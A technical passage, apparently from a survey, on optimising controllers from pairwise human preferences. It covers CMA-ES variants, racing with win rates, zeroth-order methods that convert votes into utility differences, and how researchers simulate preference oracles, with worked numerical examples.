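### Getting the ranking from comparisons

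*Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (Keselman, Shih and colleagues, 2023) obtains the ranking from a user's pairwise choices with a method called SortCMA. The method runs an ordinary sorting algorithm on the batch, and whenever two candidates must be compared, an interface shows both results to the user, who picks one. The rest of CMA-ES is unchanged. Six candidates form 15 pairs, but a good sorting algorithm needs only about ten comparisons because it infers the rest. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, the user doesn't have to compare A and C.

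Inference also spreads mistakes. Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, analyse this for Quicksort, which compares every other item with one pivot item, then sorts the two resulting groups separately. They prove that the total number of places by which items end up away from their true ranks is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of the distance in rank between the two items compared.

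The table shows a case that reaches the bound. If the worst candidate is the pivot and the user wrongly prefers it to the best, the best candidate drops to last place and the other five each move up one, a total displacement of ten. The mean then moves to (0.52, 0.76), where the cost is 6.20, so even this batch improves on the starting point. A Bradley–Terry judge would make this mistake about once in five million comparisons. Most of the judge's errors are between neighbours in the ranking, where they do the least damage. Keselman and colleagues use a different sorting algorithm, Timsort, and the proof does not apply directly to it.

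When it stops, a search with numerical scores can return the best candidate it has evaluated, but the rankings in SortCMA never compare candidates from different generations. After g generations, the user therefore picks the final setting by making g − 1 more comparisons among the generation winners. This choice depends on very few answers, and in simulations with a fallible user it was often the largest source of error. Returning the last mean instead would use more answers, but the user would not yet have seen how it performs.

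Late in a search, the two options in a pair often look the same. SortCMA lets the user have a simple rule decide such pairs, and users did so for nearly half of the comparisons in later generations. For a depth camera, the rule could pick the denser image. Keselman and colleagues reasonably think this makes the task less tiring, but it also means that the rule decides many of the close comparisons at the end, where its choices may differ from the user's.

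Their camera demonstration tuned the 35 parameters of an Intel RealSense D435 to sharpen edges in the depth image of a single scene. These parameters control how the camera matches its two images and which matches it discards. With the camera's laser on, every candidate showed a large V-shaped object clearly by the fourth generation, and the handle of a mug was sharp by the sixth. Without the laser, the V took five generations and the later trade-offs took about ten. Each run lasted 15 generations and took about 30 minutes.

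The tuned images look better than those from the factory settings, but the demonstration had no control group. Fifteen generations of 14 candidates make 210 settings, and a user who picked the best of 210 random ones might also have beaten the factory settings. Keselman and colleagues point out that many rival methods need a reward function, which this task lacks, but random search doesn't need one.

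The run was also too short to adapt the matrix C much. With Hansen's default learning rates, and ignoring the negative weights, 15 generations with 35 parameters replace less than a tenth of the initial C. That is enough to stretch the cloud of candidates along one or two consistent directions, but not to capture how 35 parameters interact. Most of the improvement probably came from moving the mean and changing the step size. Sorting 14 candidates takes at least 36 comparisons on average, so fully sorting every generation would have required more than 500 answers in the half hour, or about one every three seconds.

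### Choosing candidates that a person can tell apart

As α shrinks, a batch from one Gaussian becomes a set of small variations on the same behaviour. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, address this with CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. Their method searches a space of trajectory features and not θ itself, much as Akrour and colleagues learned a utility from descriptions of behaviour. The features may come from a neural network that compresses each trajectory into a few numbers, and the assumed utility is linear in them:

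U(τ) = ω·φ(τ)

where φ(τ) is the feature vector and ω holds the judge's unknown weights.

One established way to learn ω is to choose each query Q, the set of trajectories on show, for its information gain:

gain(Q) = H(ranking | Q, ω̂) − average over ω of H(ranking | Q, ω)

Here ω̂ is the current estimate of ω, the average runs over the values of ω that still seem plausible, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is largest when the estimate predicts a tie. For two trajectories this means ω̂·(φ₁ − φ₂) = 0, so the line joining them is perpendicular to ω̂. The second term favours queries that the judge could answer confidently, and Dennler and colleagues conclude that the trajectories should lie as far apart as possible. If the features fill a ball of radius one, with ω̂ pointing to its pole, the best query therefore spreads its trajectories around the equator.

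The judge's favourite behaviour lies at the pole given by the true ω, where the utility is 1 if ω has length one. As ω̂ approaches ω, the estimate's equator approaches the true equator, where every trajectory has a utility of zero. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre behaviour even as the estimate improves, and the judge sees no sign that her answers have had any effect.

The questions also become harder to answer. Suppose ω̂ is 30° off and the query shows two trajectories at opposite ends of a diameter, one tilted as far as possible toward the true pole and the other as far as possible away from it. Their true utilities are 0.5 and −0.5, and a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. When the error falls to 5°, the utilities are 0.09 and −0.09, and she picks the better one only 54% of the time. The trajectories are as far apart as before and look just as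 different, but they differ in ways she doesn't care about, so a pair that is easy to tell apart is not always easy to rank. If only the final estimate matters, showing her poor-looking trajectories does no harm in itself, since the robot can show its predicted favourite at the end.

CMA-ES-IG takes its candidates from the moving Gaussian instead:

1. It draws a large number of samples from the current Gaussian.
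2. It divides them into K groups with K-means, an algorithm that places each sample with the nearest group average.
3. It shows the judge the K averages, called cluster centres, and she ranks them.
4. It updates its belief about ω and passes the ranked centres to the CMA-ES update.

The mean moves toward what the judge likes, so the queries improve as the search goes on, and the clustering prevents two of them from being near-duplicates. In simulation, the queries had higher average utility than those of plain CMA-ES or of information gain alone. Despite the name, step 2 keeps only the preference for spread and doesn't use the entropy formula or the belief about ω.

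### What cluster centres do to the update

A cluster centre is an average of many samples, and averaging cancels most of what makes each sample unusual. The centres are therefore not draws from the Gaussian, as the CMA-ES update assumes. How far they depart from it can be worked out for a round cloud, three clusters and a very large number of samples, with distances in units of α:

| | Four features | 32 features |
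|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a draw from the mean | 1.88 | 5.61 |
| Distance of a centre from the mean | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average distance between two draws | 2.66 | 7.94 |
| Distance between two centres | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With four features, the cluster centres are closer together than two random draws usually are, but clustering avoids the occasional pair of near-duplicates. With 32 features, draws are almost never near-duplicates relative to α, and clustering pulls the candidates closer together. Using fewer samples per cluster would leave the centres further out. If candidates look alike because α has become too small for a person to notice the differences, clustering cannot make them distinguishable.

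Short steps also bias the step-size rule, which compares the length of the evolution path with the length expected from genuine draws. With three candidates, Hansen's default weights put all the weight on the winner. For four features, each move of the mean is then 1.04 long, while the rule assumes about 1.88. If the judge answers at random, ordinary CMA-ES leaves the logarithm of α unchanged on average, but with cluster centres α falls by about 10% a generation, to roughly a twentieth of its initial size after 30. The covariance matrix loses variance for the same reason. A judge with a clear and consistent preference can still lengthen the path enough to make α grow, so the search need not stall. But it contracts sooner than her answers justify, and the candidates become harder to tell apart. Faster contraction may also explain part of the good simulated results, since a tighter cloud around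 a good mean contains fewer poor candidates.

Hansen warns that changing candidates before the update can make the step size diverge or converge too fast. To prevent this, *Injecting External Solutions Into CMA-ES* (Hansen, 2011) proposes shortening any outside candidate whose distance from the mean, measured relative to the cloud, exceeds √d + 2d/(d + 2). That limit is 3.3 for four features, so it would never affect a centre at a distance of 1.04. The paper's experiments also injected only one outside candidate per generation. The method in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) replaces a fifth of each generation, while CMA-ES-IG replaces the whole generation.

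An earlier version, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), avoided part of the problem by using medoids, which are actual samples from the middle of each cluster. A medoid keeps much of the length of an ordinary draw, especially with many features, but choosing central samples still favours short steps. In the later version's simulated robot tasks, the judge ranked the recorded trajectory nearest to each centre, which further separates what she sees from the Gaussian. Running both versions with random answers and recording α would show how much of the contraction comes from the clustering.

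## Which controller is better when outcomes vary from run to run?

The rankings in the previous section treated each candidate as if it always performed equally well. But a gust of wind or a different patient can make two runs of the same controller turn out differently, and the judge sees only the runs. Suppose controller A always achieves a utility of 1, while controller B achieves 0 in 60% of its runs and 10 in the rest. A judge who always picks the run with the higher utility prefers A in 60% of comparisons, but B's mean utility is 4, four times A's. Even clear preferences between runs therefore don't determine which controller is better.

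A less reliable judge may even prefer B overall. With a Bradley–Terry link and β = 1, she picks A 73% of the time when B scores 0 and almost never when B scores 10, so A wins only 44% of all comparisons. The majority switches from A to B at β ≈ 0.62. Her mistakes make small score differences count for less than large ones, so her votes better reflect the controllers' mean scores.

### Cycles among controllers

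Two more controllers make the problem worse:

| Controller | Utility of a run | Mean utility | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 1 | B (60%), D (100%) |
| B | 0 (60% of runs) or 10 (40%) | 4 | C (64%), D (100%) |
| C | 2 (60% of runs) or −1 (40%) | 0.8 | A (60%), D (100%) |
| D | always −2 | −2 | none |

The percentages in the last column come from a judge who never makes mistakes. Her preferences between individual runs follow a single utility and contain no cycle, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives two other sources of cycles: a judge who prefers whichever option is better on two out of three features, and a majority vote among people who each have consistent preferences.

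Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow three concepts from voting theory to decide which controller is better. One controller beats another if its runs win more often than they lose. A Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other controller. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every controller outside it. The Copeland ranking orders controllers by how many others they beat, which is their Copeland score. In the table, there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set is A, B and C, and these three each have a Copeland score of 2, while D has 0. Members of the Smith set always rank above the other controllers in a Copeland ranking, because each member beats every outsider, while outsiders can beat only other outsiders.

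The Copeland ranking also depends on which other controllers are in the batch. If the batch contained two controllers like C, B would beat both and A would beat neither, so B would rank above A despite losing to it head to head. The Borda score instead averages a controller's winning probabilities. In the table it puts B first with 68%, ahead of A with 67% and C with 65%. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that a Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner if the comparisons between options follow a Bradley–Terry model. However, the win rates between controllers need not follow this model even if a judge's comparisons of single runs do.

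There is again a winner if we allow lotteries, which pick a controller at random. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) treats the comparison as a game in which two players each pick a controller, and notes that this game always has an equilibrium. For the controllers in the table, the equilibrium is to run A 41% of the time and B and C 29% each. No controller beats this lottery, but its mean utility is about 1.8, less than half of B's.

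Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that such a lottery also exists when θ varies continuously, under mild conditions. They also prove that a single θ is a Condorcet winner under a condition they call quite strong: for any two settings of θ, one must make every transition between states at least as likely as the other does. But the probabilities of all transitions from a state add up to one, so no transition can become more likely unless another becomes less likely. The condition therefore holds only when θ has no effect on the transitions, so the theorem covers no real tuning problem.

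### Racing the candidates for wins

The first way to rank controllers is by how often each one wins. Unlike comparing averages, this doesn't require a number for every outcome, so it suits a judge whose preferences aren't based on a utility function. Preference-based evolutionary direct policy search, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues published in 2014, uses CMA-ES to propose candidates and a "race" to find the best few in each generation.

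The race estimates the probability S that a run of X beats a run of Y. It takes n runs of each, compares every run of X with every run of Y, and computes

Ŝ = (number of comparisons that X wins) / n²

This is the Mann–Whitney statistic. Pairs that the judge cannot rank count as half a win. For example, if three runs of B score 0, 10 and 0, A wins six of the nine comparisons and Ŝ is 0.67. The nine comparisons are not independent, because they all come from the same six runs. Hoeffding's bound therefore uses n, the number of runs per controller, instead of n², the number of comparisons. The chance that Ŝ misses S by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

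With K candidates, the race repeats four steps:

1. It runs each candidate that still has an undecided comparison once more.
2. It updates Ŝ for the undecided pairs and puts an interval of radius c around each estimate.
3. It treats a pair as decided when the interval no longer contains one half.
4. It selects a candidate whose certain victories guarantee it a place among the best κ, and discards one whose certain defeats rule this out.

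The race ends when it has settled every candidate, or when the number of runs per candidate reaches a cap n_max. The radius is

c = √( ln(2K²·n_max/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is now the allowed probability of an error anywhere in the race. If the cap is high enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the race returns the best κ candidates by the Copeland ranking. This set contains the whole Smith set if there is room for it, and otherwise consists only of Smith set members. The guarantee covers one generation and says nothing about where the search ends up.

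### How many runs the guarantee needs

How high the cap must be depends on the margin Δ, the distance of S from one half. The published theorem gives the number of runs as ln(2K²·n_max/δ)/(4Δ²), but this does not follow from the radius. While the guarantee holds, Ŝ can lie anywhere within c of S. In the worst case it lies a full c closer to one half, and the interval then reaches another c beyond that. The race is sure to decide the pair only if 2c < Δ, which means

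n > 2·ln(2K²·n_max/δ) / Δ²

This is eight times the published number. Even if Ŝ equaled S exactly, the race would need c < Δ, which requires twice the published number.

The correction matters at the settings of the paper's main experiment, which had K = 7, δ = 0.2 and a cap that never exceeded 100 runs. The logarithm is then 10.8 and the radius after 100 runs is 0.23, so an interval excludes one half only if one candidate wins at least 73% of the observed comparisons. The guarantee requires a true win rate above 96% for every pair in the batch. Under the published formula, the threshold would have been 66%. Candidates that CMA-ES draws from the same Gaussian will rarely be so unequal, so the guarantee has almost no bearing on the experiment. Separating A from B, with their 60% win rate, would require a cap of about 2,830 runs of each.

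Early generations had even less evidence, because the cap started at 3 and rose by a quarter whenever a race ended undecided. Even if one candidate wins every comparison, no interval can exclude one half until the cap reaches 19, which takes nine generations. The published pseudocode ranks candidates by their number of certain victories, so all seven would be tied until then.

A high cap also requires many judgements. With 100 runs of each candidate, a pair has 10,000 possible comparisons and a batch of seven has 210,000. If every race runs to its cap, a search with 10,000 runs requires about 2.5 million judgements, which a computer program can supply but a physician can't. Most of them are unnecessary for the guarantee. Comparing each run of X with a different run of Y takes n judgements instead of n² and satisfies the same Hoeffding bound. If the two controllers have the same continuous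 distribution of outcomes, making all n² comparisons reduces the variance of Ŝ by only about a third.

On artificial data with ten options, Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that their racing algorithm drew fewer samples than an earlier one that used numerical values, usually with equal or better accuracy. They chose distributions for which win rates and means give the same ranking, so the test does not cover cases like A and B, where the two disagree.

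### Choosing doses for virtual cancer patients

The main experiment simulated chemotherapy over six months. Each month the controller observed the tumour size and toxicity and set a dose between 0 and 1. A higher dose shrank the tumour but raised toxicity, and a larger tumour or higher toxicity made death more likely. The controller was a logistic function of a weighted sum of the two observations, and the search tuned the weights.

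A fixed rule replaced the physician. It ranked a patient who survived above one who died and left two deaths unranked. Of two survivors, the one with both the smaller final tumour and the lower peak toxicity ranked higher, and the two were left unranked if each was better on one measure. The rival methods that learned from rewards used an older formula, which subtracted 60 points for a death, added 15 points for each month without a tumour, and added or subtracted 5 points each for changes in toxicity and tumour size.

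Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 simulated treatments, then tested its controller on 300 virtual patients. They repeated this procedure 100 times. No rival was better on all three of tumour size, toxicity and death rate. SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, increased its reward fastest. The two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the reward-based ones during roughly the first 4,000 treatments, but survival stayed below 20% for every method.

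In a second version with a lower risk of death, the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses, but they outperformed all the other methods on survival. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward did not express the real objective. The criticism is fair, but the result does not show that comparisons are better than rewards in general. The comparison rule put survival first by design, and a reward formula with a much larger penalty for death might have had the same effect.

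The low survival rates also make it harder for the race to decide between candidates. Suppose one candidate keeps 20% of its patients alive and another keeps none. In 80% of comparisons both patients die and each candidate gets half a win, so the better one scores only 60%, far short of the 73% required to decide a pair. Even at 45% survival against none, near the top of the range in the second version, the score is only 72.5%. The search still learned useful doses, so the program presumably ranked undecided candidates by their estimated win rates, although the pseudocode does not specify this. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that near-certainty is not necessary in every generation, because later generations can correct a poor selection.

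### Recovering the mean from a panel of judges

Controllers can also be ranked by mean utility, which puts B ahead of A. Both rankings average a margin over pairs of runs. If the margin is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average is positive for the controller that wins more often. If the margin is the difference in utility, the average is the difference between the two means. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* proves a step-by-step version of the second case. When the margin between two actions is the difference between their rewards, the controller with the best average margin also has the highest average reward.

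A single answer reveals only who won. But if many judges look at the same two runs, the size of the majority shows how far apart the utilities are, provided the link function is known. Zhang and Ying build their method, zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), on this idea. Like the sign estimate of Wang and colleagues, ZPG compares θ with a probe θ + μv in a random direction v, but it also estimates how much better or worse the probe is. Write V(θ) for the mean utility under θ. Each update takes four steps:

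1. Run the system N times under θ and N times under the probe, and pair up the runs.
2. Show each pair to M judges and record the fraction p̂ who prefer the run of the probe.
3. Convert each fraction into a difference in utility, σ⁻¹(p̂), and average the N results. This estimates V(θ + μv) − V(θ).
4. Use this estimate in place of the sign to compute the gradient, and move θ a small step toward higher utility.

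For a Bradley–Terry judge, σ⁻¹(p) is β·ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose β = 1, the panel is very large, and A always scores 1, while B scores 0 in 60% of runs and 10 in the other 40%. When B scores 0, 73% of the judges prefer A, which converts to a difference of 1. When B scores 10, about one judge in 8,000 prefers A, which converts to −9. The average over runs is 0.6·1 + 0.4·(−9) = −3, exactly the difference between the mean scores of 1 for A and 4 for B. The votes have to be converted before averaging, because pooling them first gives A 44% of the votes, which converts to a difference of only −0.25.

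Even a panel of 1,000 would usually be unanimous when B scores 10, and a unanimous vote converts to an infinite difference. ZPG therefore trims p̂ to the most extreme value that the range of possible utilities allows. The panel has to be large because, with a single judge per pair, every vote is unanimous and every converted difference has the same size. ZPG then only counts wins, and a sharp judge will lead it to choose A.

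Zhang and Ying prove that the expected squared length of the gradient, at a randomly chosen update, is of order

Hd/T + d²·√(ln M)/√M + H·d^1.5/√N

after T updates, where utilities lie between 0 and H. The three terms come from the search itself, the limited number of judges, and the variation between runs. As usual without further assumptions, the result leads only to a point where V is flat. To bring the expression down to ε, the search needs of the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, up to a logarithm. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by 256.

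The constants also depend on the proof's assumed bound on how steeply σ⁻¹ can rise over the range of possible probabilities. For a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1, that bound is about e^H, or about 485 million at H = 20, because tiny errors in p̂ become large errors in utility when votes are nearly unanimous.

In their experiment, each run lasted 20 steps. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid in which about half the squares carried a random reward or penalty, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Every update used a million answers, from 1,000 simulated judges for each of 1,000 pairs of runs. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94. Learning a reward model first and then training on it reached 1.80, with overlapping error ranges of ±0.09. Direct preference optimisation, which language model developers use and which assumes that actions have predictable results, ended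 at −4.13, though an online version reached 1.71. The gap between ZPG and the reward-model method grew to 2.13 against 1.72 when the judges followed a different, asymmetric link function, which was supplied to ZPG but not to its rivals. The gap was almost as large, at 2.02 against 1.63, when Zhang and Ying cut the panel to 100 judges.

### If the link function is wrong

The link function is hard to know when the judges are people. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, tested ZPG when it assumes a logistic link but the judges follow a linear one. They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one pair of runs per update and a panel of 101 judges. ZPG's final return fell from 1,734 to 1,346 on HalfCheetah and from 3,079 to 2,831 on Hopper. Sign-SZPO, a variant that uses only the majority's choice and so needs no link function, lost about 50 points on each. Since both methods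 faced the same change of judges, most of ZPG's loss probably came from assuming the wrong link.

ZPG still learned to control both robots. Zhang and Ying explain that the wrong link distorts the size of each estimated difference but not its sign, so ZPG moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. This explanation holds when a controller does much the same thing on every run, as these robots mostly did. It can fail when outcomes vary, because ZPG averages the distorted differences and the average can have the wrong sign.

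A small lapse rate is enough to cause this. Suppose the judges are sharp, with β = 0.2, but answer at random 5% of the time, and ZPG uses the correct β but does not account for the lapses. When B scores 0, 96.9% of judges prefer A, and ZPG estimates a difference of 0.69 instead of 1. When B scores 10, 2.5% still pick A by accident, and ZPG estimates −0.73 instead of −9. The average is 0.6·0.69 − 0.4·0.73 = +0.12. ZPG therefore ranks A slightly above B, and a larger panel would only make that result more certain. An error in β alone would not change the ranking, because it multiplies every difference by the same factor.

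Sign-SZPO avoids the link function but goes back to counting wins, so it needs another way to find which controller has the higher mean. In theory, the judge compares two batches of D runs each and prefers the batch with the higher average utility. Batches of two are enough for A and B. A judge who never errs then prefers B 64% of the time, because a single score of 10 decides the comparison. Zhang and Ying show that batches reliably identify the better controller only if the means differ by more than a threshold of order H/√D, which more updates or more pairs do not lower. Zhang and Ying also concede that people may be unable to average many runs in their heads, which favours small batches.

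The threshold also depends on the judge. If her probability of choosing a run rises linearly with the difference in utility, her average vote follows the difference in means exactly, and single runs are enough. A sharper judge picks the better run of each pair more reliably, but her votes depend more on how often each controller wins and less on the size of each win, so she can be a worse guide to the mean.

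The robot experiments used D = 1, so they did not test the batches. In a random grid world, also with D = 1, Sign-SZPO almost matched the best methods that knew the link. Evidently, the controllers that won more often there also tended to have better mean outcomes.

### Methods from 2026 that learn from comparisons alone

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still converts votes to utility differences, but its judges compare short segments instead of whole runs. Each segment's score includes the judge's estimate of how well the controller will do afterwards. It also replaces random probes with a gradient computed from the controller's action probabilities. In three simulated robot tasks, ZPG's average reward per step fell as the runs grew longer, while SP3O's held steady or rose.

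Both methods used ten runs per update and up to 50 answers per pair, but the comparison is uneven. Assmus and colleagues equalised the length of footage between SP3O and two other rivals, but not the number of answers. At 1,000 steps per run, cutting the footage into 50-step segments turns 45 pairs into 900, whereas ZPG had 25 pairs. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O still needs so many answers that it suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

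Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, instead accepts win frequency as the objective. The method starts eight runs from the same state and, at each time step, compares what happens in each run from that step on. It then makes an action more likely if the run that contained it won most of its comparisons. Yu proves that the expected update is an ordinary policy gradient in which a win rate against the other runs replaces the future reward. If the environment is deterministic, the best controller is a stable resting point of this process.

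When outcomes are random, the controller that wins most comparisons may not have the higher mean reward. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons, so the method moves toward it, even though its mean is −1.1. Comparing batches of runs could correct this, but even a judge who never errs would need to see at least seven runs of each action to prefer the safe one more than half the time. Numerical rewards don't always prevent the problem either. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rescales rewards within each group of runs, picked the action with the lower mean in all 20 of Yu's trials.

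Yu found no significant difference between the comparison method and GRPO with numerical rewards in four control tasks. However, results varied so much between random seeds that Yu could establish equivalence in only one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah. The comparison method scored 1,481, or 2,196 with an added model that accounts for differences between the states being compared.

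## How is a preference oracle simulated, and what can it test?

A program supplied most of the answers in the experiments so far. Researchers build such a simulated oracle in much the same way each time:

1. They choose a utility for trajectories and hide it from the search.
2. When the search asks about two trajectories, the program scores both.
3. The program returns only the winner.
4. When the search ends, the researchers score the final controller with the hidden utility.

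In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, every answer comes from a hidden reward that the learner cannot access during training or afterwards.

Step 4 makes it possible to calculate regret, the utility of the best controller minus that of the one the search found. In the scalar example the lowest discounted cost is 5.43, so a search that stops at K = −0.2, where the cost is 5.67, has a regret of 0.24. With a human judge, regret can't be calculated because the utilities are unknown. In larger tasks nobody knows the best controller, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, instead divides the trained controller's return by the return of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. This ratio can exceed one, because ordinary reinforcement learning does not always find the best controller either.

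A program is also fast enough to repeat an experiment many times. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one setting of a simulated hammering task used ten runs of 80,000 answers each. A person taking five seconds per answer would need more than 1,100 hours to give all 800,000. A program also lets researchers isolate the effect of one kind of error, as Lee and colleagues do by starting from a perfect judge and changing one thing at a time.

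### Eight judges and one pair of runs

Applying each oracle design to the same pair of runs shows clearly how the designs differ. Take two runs of the scalar system, each lasting ten steps from an error of 1. The error grows to 1.79 in the run with K = −0.40 and shrinks to 0.26 in the run with K = −2.26. The utility of a step is r = −(x² + u²), this time without a discount. The growing run totals −20.7, while the shrinking run has a lower total of −24.1 because it uses far more control effort.

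**The perfect judge** adds up the utility of the n steps and always picks the higher total:

U(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The oracle picks the growing run, but it would pick the shrinking run if each run lasted 12 steps or more. Even an error-free oracle's choice therefore depends on how long the runs are.

**The logistic judge** follows the Bradley–Terry model. Lee and colleagues multiply the difference in utility by a "rationality constant", which is 1/β in the notation used here. With β = 1, the judge picks the growing run 97% of the time. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the judge much more reliable at the same β. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) therefore rescales the hidden utility until the mean preference probability is 0.9.

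**The fixed-error judge** computes the correct preference and reverses it with probability ε, regardless of how much the two options differ. Lee and colleagues use ε = 0.1, and Cheng and colleagues use values up to 0.3.

**The short-sighted judge** gives late steps more weight, like a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip:

U(τ) = γⁿ⁻¹r₁ + γⁿ⁻²r₂ + … + rₙ

With γ = 0.9, the value in *B-Pref*, the totals become −14.8 for the growing run and −12.6 for the shrinking one. In this case, the supposed flaw makes the judge pick the shrinking run, as an engineer would.

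**A judge that allows ties** declares a tie when |U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)| is below a threshold, and **a judge that skips questions** gives no answer when the better of the two totals is below a threshold. Lee and colleagues turn skipping off by setting its threshold to zero, which works only if utilities are never negative. Here the utility is the negative of a cost, so a threshold of zero would make the judge skip every question.

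**A partial order** ranks one run above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The rule that replaced the physician in the dosing simulation had this form for surviving patients. With final error and total squared effort as the measures, the shrinking run has the lower error but the growing run uses less effort (2.9 against 20.2), so the two are incomparable.

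**A random linear utility** represents judges who want different things:

U(τ) = w·φ(τ)

Here φ(τ) lists features of the trajectory and w holds one judge's weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, each weighing three features, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. These users rate single trajectories as good or bad, but the same utility can be used to compare two trajectories. In the example, a judge who puts weight w on squared error and 1 − w on squared effort picks the growing run if w is below 0.55.

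| Judge | Setting | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | | Growing run |
| Logistic | β = 1 | Growing run, 97% of the time |
| Fixed error rate | ε = 0.1 | Growing run, 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Shrinking run |
| Ties | threshold 5 | Tie |
| Skips | threshold −20 | No answer |
| Partial order | final error and effort | Incomparable |
| Random linear utility | w uniform from 0 to 1 | Growing run for 55% of judges |

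Researchers can combine these designs. Kim and colleagues applied a random mixture of the *B-Pref* errors to their users' labels, changing 16% of the labels at one strength and 28% at another.

### Errors that ignore how alike the runs are

The fixed-error judge has the same margin, 1/2 − ε, on every pair, an assumption that El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues call convenient but optimistic. In the scalar example, suppose two judges compare K = −0.40 with K = −0.50 by the discounted cost J. The fixed-error judge with ε = 0.1 is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five independent answers is right about 99% of the time. The logistic judge with β = 1 is right only 51% of the time, and a majority vote would need more than 12,000 of its answers to reach the same 99%.

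For very unequal pairs, the fixed-error judge makes more mistakes than the logistic judge. It prefers K = −11, which has a cost of 122, to K = −0.40 one time in ten, while the logistic judge practically never does. The fixed-error judge therefore makes the start of a direct search harder than a logistic judge would and the end much easier, since a search near the optimum mostly compares controllers with nearly equal costs. A method that looks robust to 10% errors may still stall with a person who can't see the last small improvements.

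Fixed-rate errors can also suit methods that learn a reward. RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues, checks each answer against its current reward model's prediction. It drops doubtful answers and reverses any that the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. This check will eventually expose a wrong answer about two very different runs, but not one about a near-tie. Even so, with the number of answers held constant, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% cut RIME's success at pressing a button from 99.9% to 38.8%, and at hammering from 46.5% to 1.8%. Doubling the number of answers at the 30% rate raised its success at button pressing to 80%.

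Lee and colleagues found that two reward-learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, often did poorly with the fixed-error and logistic judges. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, judges that allowed ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect judge, probably because the reward model can't distinguish a forced choice between two nearly equal runs from a clear preference. A direct search needs its own rule for ties and skipped questions. An accept-or-reject search can keep its current candidate after a tie, but a sorting algorithm has to put one candidate first.

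### A judge that already knows the objective

Preferences are used because a utility is hard to write down, but a simulated judge needs one. Suppose the judge uses the discounted cost J of the scalar example. It then prefers the growing run however long the two runs last, because the first step of the shrinking run alone adds 6.11 to J, while the growing run would total only 5.43 even if it never ended. A search guided by this judge can reach zero regret and still return a controller under which the error grows. The experiment would show that the search follows the judge's preferences well, but it could not reveal that those preferences favor the wrong controller.

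*PrefCLM* (2024) accepts such judges, often called scripted teachers, for controlled tests but considers them unsuitable for real applications, arguing that a predefined reward is inflexible and often misses long-term information in a trajectory. Benchmark tasks are also a biased sample, because somebody has already written a working reward for each of them, and such tasks need preferences least.

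Simulating preferences by summing rewards assumes that people judge segments by their total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contrasts this with a regret model, in which the judge prefers the segment that departs less from optimal behaviour. Regret is calculated for each segment and takes into account the state in which it ends. In the ten-step example, the growing run has accumulated a penalty of 20.7, and bringing its final error of 1.79 back to zero would add another 83.0 even under optimal control. Optimal control from the start would have given a total penalty of only 25.9, so the run's regret is about 78. The shrinking run already follows the optimal gain, so its regret is almost zero. A perfect judge of summed reward therefore picks the growing run and a perfect judge of regret picks the shrinking run, although both judges use the same reward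 at every step.

The study also trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret and had them label 50 pairs. When the learning method also assumed the regret model, reward functions learned from the regret-trained group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untrained group's answers. Training people to judge by summed reward produced comparatively poor results. Unlike a judge that only adds up rewards, people also have beliefs about an agent's abilities, and a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that these beliefs significantly affect which behaviour they prefer.

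The hidden utility can also enter an experiment through the search settings. Lee and colleagues optimised all the settings of every algorithm separately for each task, much as Wang and colleagues tuned their sign estimate. Each trial of a setting uses answers, and choosing between settings requires a score. Trying 20 settings on five seeds, with 1,000 answers per run, takes 100,000 answers before the first reported run. Researchers could keep the test utility out of this process by choosing the settings on one group of hidden utilities and testing them on another. Cheng and colleagues came closer to this by fixing most of the settings of RIME's filter for all tasks and varying only one decay rate between the walking and robot-arm tasks.

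### Do the results carry over to people?

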